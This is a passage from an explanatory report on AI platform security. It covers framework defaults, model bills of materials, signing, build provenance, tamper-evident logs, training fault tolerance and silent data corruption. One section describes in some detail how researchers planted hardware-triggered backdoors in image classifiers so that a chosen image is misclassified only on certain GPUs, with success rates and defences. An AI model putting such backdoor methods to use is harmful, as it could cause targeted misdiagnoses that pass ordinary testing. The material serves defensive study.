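The cases above are the best evidence for safe defaults. The attackers who took over Ray clusters only needed an open interface that nobody had protected. A new installation should accept connections only from its own machine, require a login before it accepts any others, and exchange data in formats that cannot contain instructions. These defaults are easy to adopt in a new project but break existing programs in an established one, which is why PyTorch warned users over two versions and Ray is changing its default in stages.

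Frameworks should load old pickle files in a sandbox, which is an isolated environment. PyTorch recommends containers or virtual machines for untrusted models, but in its advice for TorchServe, a program for serving models, it cautions that a container does not guarantee isolation. A framework maker could provide a tool that opens the old file in a virtual machine with no network access or passwords, saves the weights as safetensors, and deletes the virtual machine. The hospital would need to do this only once per model. This would remove hidden code but not a backdoor in the weights.

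Fuzz testing, in which a program automatically feeds malformed input to the software, is a good way to look for memory errors. It can find mistakes like the mismatched sizes in the second flaw in PyTorch's restricted loader. GitLab's *CVE-2026-22778* (2026) describes a vLLM flaw that let an attacker run code on the server by sending a link to a malicious video. The flaw consisted of error messages that revealed memory addresses and a memory error in the software that decodes video. Fuzzing can find that kind of memory error too. The default installation did not require a login, and the attack was feasible even with an access key turned on. Fuzzing would probably not have revealed the missing login, because the software was working as designed.

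The faulty video decoder was an outside dependency of vLLM. Frameworks include many such dependencies, and a maker can pin each one to an exact version, ideally with its hash, so that nobody can slip a malicious new version into the next build. PyTorch similarly prevents anyone from overwriting the software images it uses for testing after they are published. But a pinned version keeps its known flaws until the maker updates it, so the maker also has to check regularly for security fixes.

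Makers should also sign their releases, but a signature does not help if an intruder altered the program before the maker signed it. PyTorch therefore builds each release from scratch on a temporary machine, which it then discards. For everyday tests, it reuses some machines and stored results to save time and hardware, and it accepts that an intruder could tamper with them. Release builds are much slower, but an intruder who has taken over a test machine cannot use it to tamper with the next release. PyTorch also keeps the passwords for publishing releases out of its code repository's storage, which adds a manual step.

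Finally, a maker should publish a threat model and provide a private channel for reporting flaws. PyTorch has both, and llama.cpp's *Security Policy* covers similar subjects, including untrusted models and environments. Cloud providers can use a clear threat model to work out which protections they have to add. For example, Red Hat says version 3.0 of its OpenShift AI platform applies Ray's recommended network protections by default.

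A threat model can also exclude real problems from what counts as a vulnerability. PyTorch does this with unsafe model files and open distributed connections, so they may never get a CVE number or a fix. Ray's missing login did get a CVE number, but there was no corrected version for two years, so administrators could not clear the warning by updating. A maker that excludes a known danger should at least have the software warn the operator at start-up, as Ray now does when an operator turns the login off.

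### Who pays when the software is free?

Few of these projects depend only on volunteers. Meta, Microsoft, NVIDIA and Anyscale each developed at least one of them. Ray has since moved to the PyTorch Foundation, and the Linux Foundation's *PyTorch Foundation Welcomes Ray* reports more than 237 million downloads of it. But security work still needs funding, and even well-known projects leave some of it undone. vLLM's developers decided that repairing an old engine was not worth the effort. Sarathi-Serve is a research project, and researchers often have little reason to maintain code after publishing their results.

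It is reasonable to expect a volunteer project to choose safe defaults and state what it does not protect against. Continuous fuzzing, outside reviews and fixes for old versions need money, which the companies that profit from the software are better able to provide. According to Oligo, SGLang listed AMD, NVIDIA, Google Cloud and Microsoft Azure as adopters while its fixes were incomplete. Any of them could have assigned an engineer to finish the fixes, which would have cost far less than having every user protect their own installation.

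The Cyber Resilience Act will shift some of the security work to manufacturers. From December 2027, a manufacturer that finds a flaw in an open-source component of its product must report it to the project and, if it writes a fix, share the code. These duties help only with flaws that somebody finds, and they do not require anyone to fund a project's routine work. They will mostly not apply to cloud companies that only offer vLLM as a service.

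The Act doesn't cover the hospital's diagnostic software either, so the hospital has to rely on a contract. If the model depends on an engine that the engine's developers no longer repair, the contract should require the medical software company to fix the engine or move the model to another one at its own expense.

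## How can a model and the software under it be traced to their origins?

The hospital can hold its supplier to such a contract only if it knows which engine its diagnostic model depends on. The model also depends on many other things. The medical software company probably started from another developer's base model, trained it on scans from several sources and used open-source code. If any of these turns out to be faulty, the hospital needs to know quickly whether the fault affects its own model.

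### What a model BoM records

Software companies often list a program's components in a software bill of materials (SBOM). A model bill of materials (model BoM) adds items specific to machine learning. ETSI's examples include the training and test datasets, the pretrained model, the model's structure, and properties such as its accuracy. The list is nested because a base model or dataset can have its own BoM.

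A short entry for the hospital's model might look like this, with invented values and shortened hashes:

| Item | Sample entry |
|---|---|
| Model | ChestRead 4.2, which sorts chest scans into 14 findings |
| Weights | One safetensors file, hash 7c1e…90ab |
| Base model | Vision Transformer with public pretrained weights, hash e05d…3f17 |
| Training data | 410,000 scans from three hospitals, hash 19b8…c402 |
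| Test data and result | 20,000 scans from a fourth hospital, 93% correct |
| Training code | The company's own code, version 118, hash a6f0…5d2e |
| Framework | PyTorch 2.9.0 |
| Driver and GPU | NVIDIA driver 580.95, A100 for training and testing |
| Signer | The medical software company, 12 December 2025 |

The hashes identify the exact files, and the version numbers help when somebody discovers a flaw. For example, when the memory flaw in PyTorch's restricted loader became public, a company with BoMs for all its models could have searched them for PyTorch versions before 2.10.0 and found ChestRead within minutes. It could also search the BoMs for a dataset that turned out to contain altered scans.

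This entry lists the framework and driver versions the company used to train the model. The hospital's server may run the model on other versions, which change with every update, so they belong in a separate record for the server. If the hospital adapts the model to its own archive, it creates new weights and needs a new BoM that names ChestRead 4.2 as the base model.

Attackers can also use a BoM, since if it shows that a server runs an old version of PyTorch, they know which flaw to try. ETSI therefore advises companies to list only what suits the BoM's purpose, and to keep private items separate from public ones, under strict access control. This is sensible, but a supplier could also use the private part to hide an embarrassing dataset. The hospital could ask for an independent auditor to read that part.

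### ETSI's model BoM service

A BoM in an ordinary file is easy to rewrite after something has gone wrong. With ETSI's optional service, the platform vouches for the record:

1. During training or testing, the application sends the platform the relevant details, such as the dataset, the base model and the training server.
2. The platform hashes or signs them with a key that it supplies and protects.
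3. It puts the result into a "proof manifest" and returns this to the application.
4. An investigator can later use the proof to check that nobody has changed the record.

With a signature, the proof is roughly

proof = Sign(platform's key, H(record))

where H is a hash function. ETSI recommends protecting the key with hardware, for example by computing signatures inside a TEE. An intruder who controls the operating system should then be unable to sign a false record, although the memory attacks on TEEs described earlier did recover signing keys.

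The proof is stronger if someone other than the model's developer owns the platform. If the software company trained ChestRead on rented servers, the cloud provider's platform signed the record, and the provider has little reason to lie about the company's datasets. If the company used its own servers, it controlled both the record and the key used to sign it.

In ETSI's procedure, the platform does not check whether the details are true. It could check some of them, such as its own driver version and GPU model, but it would have to rely on the company's account of where the scans came from.

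ETSI also leaves the format of the proof open, saying it "needs further research and standardization before model BoM can be widely used". Until the format is standardized, the hospital may receive a valid proof from one provider's platform but have no software that can read it.

### CycloneDX and SPDX

Suppliers have two main formats for the BoM. One is CycloneDX, which began in 2017 at OWASP, a software security community. Ecma International, a standards body, adopted version 1.7 in December 2025 as *Standard ECMA-424* (2025). CycloneDX can describe a model and its datasets, as well as the hardware, firmware and operating system beneath them.

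A model's entry includes a model card, a structured summary of the model. CycloneDX's *Authoritative Guide to AI ML BOM* covers the model's parts, technical limitations, fairness assessments and environmental effects. Developers can add settings under names they choose because, according to CycloneDX, no fixed list could cover every model.

Some features help a reader judge how far to trust a record. According to Ecma International's *Overview*, a supplier can mark a list of components as complete, incomplete or unknown, and can name the person, tool or company behind each piece of information. The supplier can also separate declared training steps from observed ones. These training details can go into a document with tighter access, in line with ETSI's advice about private items.

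CycloneDX announced version 2.0 for autumn 2026 and expected Ecma's approval in December. In the new version, each conclusion comes with its evidence, a level of confidence and the name of whoever reached it. A supplier and an independent auditor could record different conclusions in the same document, and the hospital would see both.

SPDX, a Linux Foundation project, offers something similar. Version 3.0.1 already has an AI profile, a set of fields and rules for AI systems, although ETSI's specification describes model BoMs as a future feature of SPDX 3.0. A record that conforms to the profile must give exactly one concluded licence for each AI package, which helps a company that builds on somebody else's base model. ISO (2026) has a draft international standard based on SPDX 3.0.

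The first release candidate of SPDX 3.1 appeared in January 2026, and SPDX's *News & Announcements* (2026) listed no final version by mid-October. *What's new in SPDX 3.1* (Bennet, 2026) describes new profiles for hardware, services, supply chains and operations. The number of relationship types, which state how one item depends on another, rises from 59 to 76. These additions could let a record connect the hospital's model more precisely to the server it runs on.

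How much the supplier fills in matters more to the hospital than which of the two formats it uses. G7 (2026) guidance on SBOMs for AI, from a group led by the Italian and German cybersecurity agencies, may help. It sorts the information to record into clusters, including metadata, properties of the whole system, and models. The hospital could attach that list to its contract.

### Model signing

A BoM describes a model, while a signature ties its files to somebody's key. The Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF) has a common format for such signatures, which Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues (2025), in *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification*, presented in June 2025. The signing program hashes every file that belongs to the model, such as the weights, settings and datasets, and then signs the whole list:

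signature = Sign(company's key, list of file hashes)

Replacing only a settings file invalidates the signature, even if the weights are unchanged. The signature is a separate file, so the company does not have to repackage the model to sign it. The company could also include the bill of materials (BoM) among the signed files.

A signature protects the hospital better than the published hashes that EN 304 223 requires. If the company publishes a hash on the same website as the model, an intruder who replaces the model can also replace the hash, but would need the company's secret key to forge a signature.

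Anyone checking a model still has to know whose signature to expect, because an attacker can alter the model and add a valid signature with a different key. Sigstore's *Taming the Wild West of ML* introduces version 1.0 of the signing software, and its command for checking a model therefore includes the expected signer's identity. Companies can also use their own certificates or plain keys, but then they need a safe way to tell customers which key is theirs.

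### Build provenance for the software underneath

Makers build the framework, driver and firmware beneath the model from source code and supply them as finished programs. An intruder in the build process can add malicious code that no reviewer of the source would see. Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts (SLSA) addresses this with build provenance, a record of who built a program, by what process and from which inputs.

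SLSA (2025) released the last draft of version 1.2 for comment in November 2025, and the final text made no further changes. SLSA defines three levels for builds:

- Level 1: The maker publishes provenance. This catches mistakes, but forging it is trivial.
- Level 2: A hosted build platform generates and signs the provenance, which protects against tampering after the build.
- Level 3: The platform also prevents builds from influencing one another and keeps the signing key away from the build steps. This protects against tampering during the build.

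An SLSA level applies to one build, not to the components in it. The vLLM project, for example, could reach level 3 and still include a video decoder with no provenance. Provenance does not replace an SBOM, because the build platform may not be able to list every dependency. SLSA compares an SBOM to the ingredients label on food, and compares its own rules to the hygiene standards and sealed lids that make the label believable.

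SLSA's definitions are broad enough that training can count as a build, with datasets as inputs and weights as the output. A signed statement from the training platform would then provide some of the same evidence as ETSI's proof, in a format that already exists.

### Who produces each record, and who checks it?

| Record | Current version | Produced by | Checked by |
|---|---|---|---|
| CycloneDX model BoM | 1.7 | Software company, with details from suppliers of its base model and data | Hospital or its auditor |
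| SPDX model BoM | 3.0.1 | The same | The same |
| ETSI's proof for a BoM | No standard format | Platform on which the company trained the model | Hospital or a regulator |
| OpenSSF model signature | Format of June 2025 | Software company | Cloud platform or hospital, before loading the model |
| SLSA build provenance | 1.2 | Build platform of the framework, driver or firmware maker | Package registry, cloud provider or hospital |

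The cloud provider is in the best position to check the lower layers because it installs them for many customers at once. It could combine these records with measured boot to find which servers a fault affects. The measurements identify the firmware on a server, and the firmware's SBOM shows whether it contains the faulty EDK II code. The Cyber Resilience Act will require manufacturers to keep SBOMs, so the provider can at least ask for them.

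Interest in these practices is growing, but it is hard to tell how many suppliers follow them, how many published models have a BoM or a signature, or how many customers check them. CycloneDX counts more than 300 tools that support its format, mainly for ordinary software. SPDX announced several new tools in September and October 2026, including Pitloom, which generates records for AI models from files in formats such as PyTorch and safetensors. HiddenLayer, a security company that helped write the OpenSSF format, reports that NVIDIA's model catalogue and Google's Kaggle are adopting it.

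### Tamper-evident logs

A BoM covers how the company made a model. An investigator needs logs to find out what happened to the model afterwards. ETSI (2023) lists three typical events specific to AI: changing a model's parameters, selecting training data, and deleting a model's files. The platform should also log general events such as logins and configuration changes. Applications send their logs to the platform, which converts them to a common format and stores them.

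ETSI names three groups of readers: system administrators, maintenance staff and government supervisors. Each group needs different access. For example, a technician investigating a crash doesn't need to know which patient's scan was in the query, but a regulator examining a wrong diagnosis may.

Under the 2026 specification, the platform must be able to restrict administrators too. An administrator, or an intruder with a stolen administrator password, can do more damage than most users and is well placed to delete the evidence. The provider could let administrators read error messages but not edit or delete them, and give the right to delete old logs to someone who does not run the servers.

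Such restrictions can fail, so ETSI also recommends using hashes to reveal changes. One method is to chain the entries in the same way as the start-up measurements described earlier. The toy hash in that example was the remainder after dividing by 97. With that hash, four entries with hashes 12, 34, 56 and 78 give a final value of 03. If someone deletes the third entry, the remaining three give 94, and the mismatch reveals the change.

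For large collections of logs, ETSI suggests a Merkle tree, which combines hashes in pairs until only one, the root, remains. Suppose an intruder alters the third of four log files:

| Level | Original files | After the change |
|---|---|---|
| Hashes of the files | 12, 34, 56, 78 | 12, 34, 57, 78 |
| Hashes of the pairs | H(1234) = 70, H(5678) = 52 | H(1234) = 70, H(5778) = 55 |
| Root | H(7052) = 68 | H(7055) = 71 |

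The checker finds that the root is wrong, then that the first pair is correct and the second is not, and so traces the change to the third file. This takes only about 20 steps in a tree of about a million files. A simple chain would also reveal the change, but the checker might have to recalculate the chain from the beginning.

Both methods depend on a copy of the correct final value that the intruder cannot reach. An administrator who can rewrite both the logs and the stored root can make them match again. Deleting the newest entries from a chain is even easier, because the shorter chain is still consistent and only a separate copy of the latest value reveals the deletion. ETSI suggests keeping these values in a security chip, in a TEE or on a remote server, but does not specify how. If the provider sent the root to the hospital every hour, the hospital could detect changes to older logs,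 but an intruder could still alter entries from the last hour unnoticed.

In the last step of ETSI's 2023 procedure, the platform returns the requested logs and the result "if verification succeeds". An investigator needs the logs most when verification fails, so the platform should return them in both cases and mark the damaged part. Elsewhere in its report, ETSI describes the same interface in a way that seems to allow this.

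### What can a valid record still get wrong?

A valid signature on ChestRead 4.2 shows that someone with the software company's key signed these files, but not that the training scans were clean. If an attacker altered 500 scans before the company hashed the dataset, the poisoned dataset would still match its hash. SLSA has a similar limit and states that it does not address organisations that produce malicious software on purpose.

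Some lines of the sample entry are easier to check than others. The hospital can check the weights by hashing them itself. An auditor with access to the training data can confirm that the data match the recorded hash, but cannot confirm that the company trained on this dataset and no other, because the weights contain no list of the scans used in training.

Other lines in a BoM are only descriptions. In SPDX, the field for information about training is free text, so a vague or false account is as valid as a careful one. Tools that fill in a BoM automatically save work and prevent typing errors, but somebody else entered much of the information they copy.

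Observations by an independent platform would be better evidence. While the company trains a model, the platform could hash each dataset as the training program reads it, add its own driver version and GPU model, and sign the result. CycloneDX already has a place to record observed steps. ETSI's service could also store such a record, but ETSI does not require platforms to make these observations.

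Repeating the work would be a more thorough test. If two independent build platforms produce identical programs from the same source, an intruder could have altered the program only by tampering with both platforms in the same way. Testing a large model like this would mean paying for its training twice. The two results might also differ without any tampering, because GPUs do not all calculate in exactly the same way.

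### Identical weights, different answers

Computers round numbers to a limited number of digits, so the order of addition can affect the total. Different GPUs add in different orders. In *Hardware-Triggered Backdoors*, Möller, Imgrund and colleagues (2026) ran a calculation whose exact result is 1 and got about 0.99999994 on an NVIDIA A100 and 0.99999905 on an H100.

Such differences rarely matter, because a model's top answer usually scores far higher than the others. But if "healthy" scores only 0.0000002 higher than "tumour" on one card, a rounding difference on another card could reverse the diagnosis.

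The researchers showed that an attacker can cause this deliberately. They first adjusted a model's weights until it was close to switching its classification of one chosen image, while barely changing its other behaviour. They then searched for tiny further changes that made the model classify the image differently on two cards. Some of these changes only rearranged the weights and would have had no effect in exact arithmetic.

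They tested three well-known image classifiers on an H100, an A100, an A100 partition created with MIG, an A40 and a Quadro RTX 6000. For each pair, they made 100 attempts with randomly chosen images:

| Model | Success in making two cards disagree | Success in making only one chosen card err | Backdoors left after one step of further training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vision Transformer | 94–98%, averaged for each card | 64–93% | 6.0% |
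| ResNet-18 | 100%, with one exception | 90–99% | 0.3% |
| EfficientNetV2-S | 100% | 94–99% | 0% |

The exception was ResNet-18 on the A100 and its MIG partition, where the results were bit-for-bit identical, so the attack had no difference to exploit. For the other two models, partitioning the same kind of card was enough to change the answer. The altered models kept a median of 99.8% of their original performance, so an ordinary accuracy test would be unlikely to reveal the attack.

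ChestRead could therefore pass the company's tests on an A100 and misread a particular scan on the hospital's H100s. If a doctor reported the mistake, the company might run the same scan on its A100 and get the right answer. The weights, hash and signature would be the same on both machines.

The attack is narrow, however, because the attacker has to choose the images in advance, and the success rate fell below 50% with more than four images. An attacker normally cannot know what a future patient's scan will look like, so the experiment does not show a way to cause misdiagnoses across a hospital. The danger is greater when the attacker also supplies the image, as in a fraudulent insurance claim. The researchers tested only NVIDIA cards and image classifiers, and processed one image at a time.

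Incidental changes in how the models ran did not reliably stop the backdoors. Processing several images together stopped some but left others almost intact, and running the models at lower precision left 10% to 25% of the backdoors working. Training the models a little further on clean data was the best defence.

Further training changes the weights, so the old hash and signature no longer match. Whoever does the training has to test the model again, update the BoM and sign the new version. A hospital that did this itself might also become the system's provider under the AI Act, so it is better for the software company to do the training, as the last step before signing. Training at that stage would deal with a backdoor in a public base model, but it would not protect against a dishonest software company.

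An easier precaution is to test the model on the kind of GPU the hospital will use, with the same partitioning and precision. The BoM should record that hardware, and the logs should record which card produced each answer, so that an investigator can repeat a disputed diagnosis on the right machine. Maruseac and colleagues plan to let signatures include the hardware.

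## How does a platform keep training going through faults and attacks?

The software company could do that last round of training on one server in a short session. Training a large language model takes thousands of GPUs weeks or months, and some of them will fail in that time. Usually every GPU has to finish its part of a training step before any can start the next, so one failure stops them all.

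If parts fail independently, failures become more frequent in proportion to the number of parts:

time between failures in the cluster = time between failures of one part ÷ number of parts

If each network link fails once in five years (43,800 hours), a cluster with 100,000 links has a link failure about every 26 minutes. *MCCL* (2026) cites a similar estimate of less than half an hour.

### Failure records from 2024 to 2026

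Meta's Llama 3 run in 2024 is the best-known example, with 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days. Two newer records are from 2026. *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs*, by Salpekar, Varma and colleagues, was written mostly at Meta. Lablup's *From Detection to Recovery* covers the training of Solar Open, a Korean language model. The last column of this table divides the total GPU-days of work by the number of interruptions. For the 32,000-GPU job, it assumes eight GPUs per server.

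| Run | GPUs | Time between interruptions | GPU-days per interruption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 | Up to 16,384 | 3.1 hours | 2,100 |
| Meta's later job | About 32,000 | 2.6 hours | 3,500 |
| Meta's estimate for a larger cluster | About 100,000 | 18 minutes | 1,250 |
| Solar Open | 480 | 56 hours | 1,100 |

The operators did not count interruptions in quite the same way, so small differences mean little. But Meta's largest cluster appears to fail more often than its size alone would explain. If it had the same failure rate per GPU as the 32,000-GPU job, it would fail only about every 50 minutes.

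Hardware caused 78% of the interruptions in that job, most often the GPUs' memory. People also stop training on purpose. *Robust LLM Training Infrastructure at ByteDance* (Wan, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports 9,582 manual restarts in three months, about 17% of all incidents, mostly to change code or data.

A few faulty servers can cause much of the disruption. On the Solar Open cluster, three of the 63 servers accounted for more than half the times operators left a server out of a job. The software company has much less to worry about, since one server with the same failure rate would fail about once every 140 days.

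### How often should training save its work?

A checkpoint is the saved state of a training run. It contains the model's weights and whatever else the run needs to continue, such as the run's place in the training data and the optimiser's running averages, which determine how much to change each weight. After a failure, the run returns to the last checkpoint and repeats the work done since then.

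The recovery point objective (RPO) is the most work a company accepts losing. If it is one hour, the company has to save at least hourly.

Saving more often reduces the work lost in a failure but takes more time. Suppose each save stops training for a time C, the interval between saves is T, and the mean time between failures is M. Saving then takes up a share C/T of the time. A failure comes on average halfway through an interval, so it destroys T/2 of work once in every M:

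share of time lost ≈ C/T + T/(2M)

The total is lowest where a slightly longer interval would save exactly as much time as it costs. Setting the derivative to zero gives

−C/T² + 1/(2M) = 0, so T = √(2CM)

At this interval the two losses are equal and together come to √(2C/M). With failures every three hours, the results are:

| Time per save | Interval | Lost to saving | Lost to repeated work | Total |
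|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 minutes | 20 minutes | 25% | 5.6% | 30.6% |
| 5 minutes | 42 minutes (best) | 11.9% | 11.7% | 23.6% |
| 5 minutes | 90 minutes | 5.6% | 25% | 30.6% |
| 30 seconds | 13 minutes (best) | 3.8% | 3.6% | 7.5% |

Faster saves therefore take less time away from training and make it practical to save more often. If saving is slow, a strict RPO can use up much of the run's time. With five-minute saves, a company that refused to lose more than ten minutes of work would spend half the run saving.

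The formula is an approximation that treats failures as equally likely at any moment and works best when C is much smaller than M. It also leaves out restart time, which adds to the loss but does not change the best interval. If each restart takes ten minutes, the share lost rises by 10/180, or 5.6 percentage points.

Lablup applied the formula to the training of Solar Open. With a failure every 56.2 hours and saves of about 18 seconds, the best interval was 45 minutes, but the operators saved every 134 minutes in the main phase of training. Saving checkpoints and repeating lost work therefore took 2.2% of the time instead of about 1.3%, a difference equal to the work of about four GPUs. Loading data and the checkpoint after a restart took another 33 minutes on average. On a cluster that fails this rarely, faster recovery would save more time than using the best interval.

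### Faster saves and smaller restarts

Training software can shorten the pause by copying the checkpoint to ordinary server memory and writing it to disk while the GPUs continue. Wan and colleagues' system at ByteDance saves after every training step and slows training by less than 0.9%. It stores each server's backup outside the group of machines likely to fail together, so the backup survives if the server breaks. It also keeps spare servers ready. A three-month job on 9,600 GPUs spent up to 97% of its time doing useful work.

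Restarts become the main problem on the largest clusters. At 100,000 GPUs, Salpekar and colleagues needed up to ten minutes to restart after a failure and expected failures 18 minutes apart, which left only 44% of the time for training. They divided the GPUs into groups that each held a full copy of the model. When a GPU fails, only its group restarts, then copies the current state from the other groups. This cut the pause to three minutes and raised useful time to 80%. Skipping some of a group's work could make the model worse, but the researchers found no significant effect in tests on 256 GPUs, from which they had to extrapolate to the full cluster.

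Operators can also make failures rarer by keeping faulty machines out of the next attempt. *Nemotron-H* (2025) reports that an NVIDIA service that does this increased the mean time between failures 3.3 times. In the example with five-minute saves, that would reduce the loss from 23.6% to 13%.

### When a chip gives the wrong answer

In silent data corruption (SDC), a chip computes a wrong result and reports no error. Unlike with a crash, the operator gets no warning, and training continues with the wrong number. During each step, the GPUs combine their gradients (the corrections they have calculated for the weights), so one bad gradient can affect every copy of the model. In a case at Meta, 32 neighbouring weights out of two trillion jumped by more than ten million.

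Operators of large clusters regularly see silent data corruption (SDC). *LLM-PRISM* (2026) cites six interruptions during the Llama 3 run and Google's estimate of one event every week or two while training Gemini. A later Meta job had 37 interruptions from SDC and other numerical errors, which engineers traced to seven servers. SDC affects chips from more than one maker. *Architecting for Hardware Diversity* (2026) lists it among the faults Meta had to resolve on AMD's MI350X.

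These figures include only errors that somebody noticed. *Safeguarding LLM Training at Scale* (Lei, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes continuous checks of calculations during 35 million GPU-hours of training at ByteDance. The checks found 18 incidents on 13 faulty GPUs, and only three of the incidents caused a visible failure. At that rate, 10,000 GPUs would have one incident about every eight days.

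Error-correcting memory (ECC) does not prevent most of these errors because, as the *Laguna M.1/XS.2 Technical Report* (2026) explains, it protects stored data but not the circuits that do the arithmetic. It can also miss errors in memory. Lei and colleagues traced one incident to a flipped bit in GPU memory that ECC had missed.

Testing chips only when they are new misses many faults. In *SDCs in the Wild* (2026), Zheng, Wang and colleagues examined 23 faulty GPUs from ByteDance's clusters. Tests before deployment had caught only a quarter of them, and 40% showed their first error after about a year of use. Many gave wrong results only for certain operations and ranges of numbers. Temperature, clock speed and error counts looked normal.

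### How to detect it

Operators can detect faulty GPUs by comparing results that should be identical. In the Laguna project, the training software periodically hashed the copies of the model held by different groups of GPUs. If one copy differed, a GPU in that group was probably faulty. This check adds little overhead, but it misses errors that enter a gradient before the groups combine their results, because every copy then receives the same wrong update and the hashes still match.

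A checksum can test an individual calculation. Most of the work in training is multiplying tables of numbers, called matrices. Adding up each row of the product AB should give the same totals as first adding up the rows of B and then multiplying by A:

(AB)1 = A(B1)

Here 1 is a column of ones, so multiplying by it adds up each row. Suppose A has the rows (1, 2) and (3, 4), and B has the rows (5, 6) and (7, 8). The product has the rows (19, 22) and (43, 50), which add up to 41 and 93. The rows of B add up to 11 and 15, and multiplying A by those totals also gives 41 and 93. If a faulty chip computed 23 instead of 22, the first row of the product would add up to 42 instead of 41, which would reveal the error.

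In practice, the totals rarely match exactly because of rounding. Lei and colleagues used more precise totals to distinguish faults from rounding, then repeated suspicious calculations when the GPUs were idle. They also compared the results of calculations that training already does twice. They tested only a sample of the matrix multiplications to keep the slowdown to 0.86%.

Their system identified all eight faulty machines in a test, while the chip vendor's diagnostic programs identified two. The comparison is somewhat unfair to the vendor, because these GPUs had passed stress tests before entering the cluster, so they were the kind such tests miss. ByteDance had earlier reported that the diagnostics identified about 70% of faulty GPUs.

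Once operators suspect a fault, they have to find the faulty GPU. Zheng and colleagues start two halves of the cluster from the same checkpoint, run the same data through both and look for the first difference. This works only if training is deterministic, meaning that healthy chips always produce exactly the same bits. Framework makers can offer a deterministic mode for this. Zheng and colleagues measured almost no slowdown from theirs, but the mode that Meta's engineers use to diagnose single servers turns off some optimisations.

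Experiments on smaller models, with no more than about 1.3 billion parameters, suggest ways to limit the damage. Altenbernd and Wiesner (2026), in *Exploring Silent Data Corruption as a Reliability Challenge in LLM Training*, repeated the latest training step whenever an update looked harmful. Xia, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *TrainSDC*, protected the most vulnerable calculations, which slowed training by 1.65% to 6.76%. In the simulations behind *The Anatomy of Silent Data Corruption* (2026), single-bit flips were a minority of errors, so a defence tested only against them may do worse on real hardware.

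### What chip makers and cloud providers can do about SDC

Chip makers screen chips at the factory, protect memory and connections, and supply diagnostic programs. *Connecting the Impact of Silent Data Corruption with Different Training Characteristics*, from Amazon, notes that some hardware blocks remain unprotected. Only chip makers can add checks to those blocks. NVIDIA's *Silent Errors in Large Scale LLM Training*, a summary of a talk, describes work on such errors from chip design to data centres but gives no error rates. Those rates would help customers decide how much checking to pay for.

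Cloud providers can test GPUs throughout their life and withdraw suspicious ones. A single passed test is weak evidence that a GPU is healthy. After Lei and colleagues restarted a faulty GPU, it passed every test, but the fault returned a month later. A provider that relied on the test would have given the GPU to its next customer. Customers often have the best evidence, because the fault may appear only in their calculations, so providers should accept their reports and keep a history for each GPU.

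### ETSI's recovery service

For the recovery service that ETSI requires on training platforms, ETSI's 2023 report gives this procedure:

1. A hardware monitor watches the accelerators, a system monitor watches the rest of the platform, and the recovery module watches the training software. All three work at the same time.
2. When one of them finds a problem, it alerts the recovery module, or the module acts on its own finding.
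3. The module saves the state of training at that moment.
4. It analyses the cause and responds, for example by moving the work to other accelerators or restarting a server.
5. Once the problem is resolved, it resumes training from the saved state.

The third step is often impossible. If a GPU has lost its connection to the server, nobody can copy its memory. The platform then needs a checkpoint from before the failure, but ETSI does not require regular checkpoints or limit how much training progress can be lost. A customer should put a recovery point objective (RPO) and a maximum restart time in its contract.

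The service also depends on an alert, which a GPU with silent corruption may not trigger. A platform could therefore meet ETSI's requirement and still continue training on wrong results for weeks.

### When the checkpoint is part of the problem

ETSI's service also has to respond to attacks, but saving the state when it detects one can be harmful. Suppose an intruder alters a model's weights on Monday and the company notices on Thursday. Every checkpoint saved after the change contains it, so restoring the latest one brings it back. The company has to go back to Sunday's checkpoint and lose four days of work. ETSI's 2023 procedure has no step for choosing an older checkpoint.

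Silent corruption causes the same problem. Zheng and colleagues estimate that a fault that shows up only once in about 10,000 steps can corrupt ten or more checkpoints before anyone notices.

Keeping every checkpoint is rarely practical. One Solar Open checkpoint took up about 1.3 TB, so saving every 13 minutes would produce over 140 TB a day. A company could keep all checkpoints for a few hours and one a day for a month. The daily copies would take up about 39 TB. The account that runs the training should not be able to alter or delete these older copies, since an intruder using that account could otherwise destroy them first.

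A checkpoint saved after a compromise can still have a valid hash or signature, so passing that check does not make it safe to restore. Automatic recovery also increases the danger of pickle files, which can run code when loaded. An attacker who has hidden code in a stored checkpoint only has to crash one machine, perhaps with deliberate bit flips, and the platform may load the file without anyone inspecting it.

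After an attack, the provider should first return the machines to a known state, using the minimal system if necessary, and check them by attestation. The company should wait until this is done before loading a checkpoint from before the intrusion, and it should test the model before continuing training.

Each checkpoint is also a copy of the weights that a thief could steal. ETSI's confidentiality rule for stored models should cover checkpoints on disk, but backups in other servers' memory are easier to overlook. If training takes place inside a TEE, the software has to encrypt each checkpoint before it leaves, or the cloud provider can read it. Automatic recovery needs access to the decryption key, so the key broker should release it only to machines that pass attestation. When training ends, the company should delete the checkpoints it no longer needs and destroy their keys.

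## Can the platform defend models against attacks made through their inputs?

An attacker can obtain a good imitation of a model without access to its checkpoint or the machine that holds it. Suppose the medical software company also offers ChestRead, its chest-scan model, as an online service where hospitals open accounts and send in scans. A competitor can also open an account and, by choosing its queries carefully, might copy the model or find out whose scans trained it. Encryption, attestation and TEEs would not stop this, because the model would be processing a paying customer's queries as designed.

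ETSI recommends that platforms offer a service to detect attacks made through a model's inputs. Detectors can make copying a model slower and more expensive, but in published tests, attackers who knew how a detector worked could still get past it.

### The attacks ETSI wants detected

- Altered inputs: the attacker changes an input slightly so that the model gets it wrong, often too slightly for a person to notice. Researchers call such inputs adversarial examples. Sharma, Torres-Arias and colleagues (2026), in *Landseer*, a study of how defences work together, cite altered medical images that changed a diagnosis and small stickers that fooled traffic-sign detectors.
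- Copying through answers: the attacker sends many inputs, records the answers and trains another model on them. Unlike theft of the weights from memory, this requires only an account.
- Inferring private data: the attacker uses the answers to learn about the training data, for example whether a certain patient's scan was included. If everyone in the training set had lung cancer, that fact alone reveals a diagnosis.
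- Wasting energy or time: the input makes the model do far more work than usual, for example by provoking a very long answer. The operator pays for the electricity, and other customers wait.

In 2023, ETSI listed only altered inputs and model copying as attacks for this service to address, and wrote that a platform "could" detect them. The 2026 specification covers all four attacks and uses "should". It addresses prompt injection, in which hidden instructions take over a language model, under tenant isolation instead.

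### Detection without access to the model

ETSI wants the detector to be "model-agnostic", meaning it works without knowledge of the model's internals. A cloud provider may host thousands of different models, and ETSI does not consider it the platform's job to look inside them. A model-agnostic detector also suits tenants who want to keep their weights secret from the provider.

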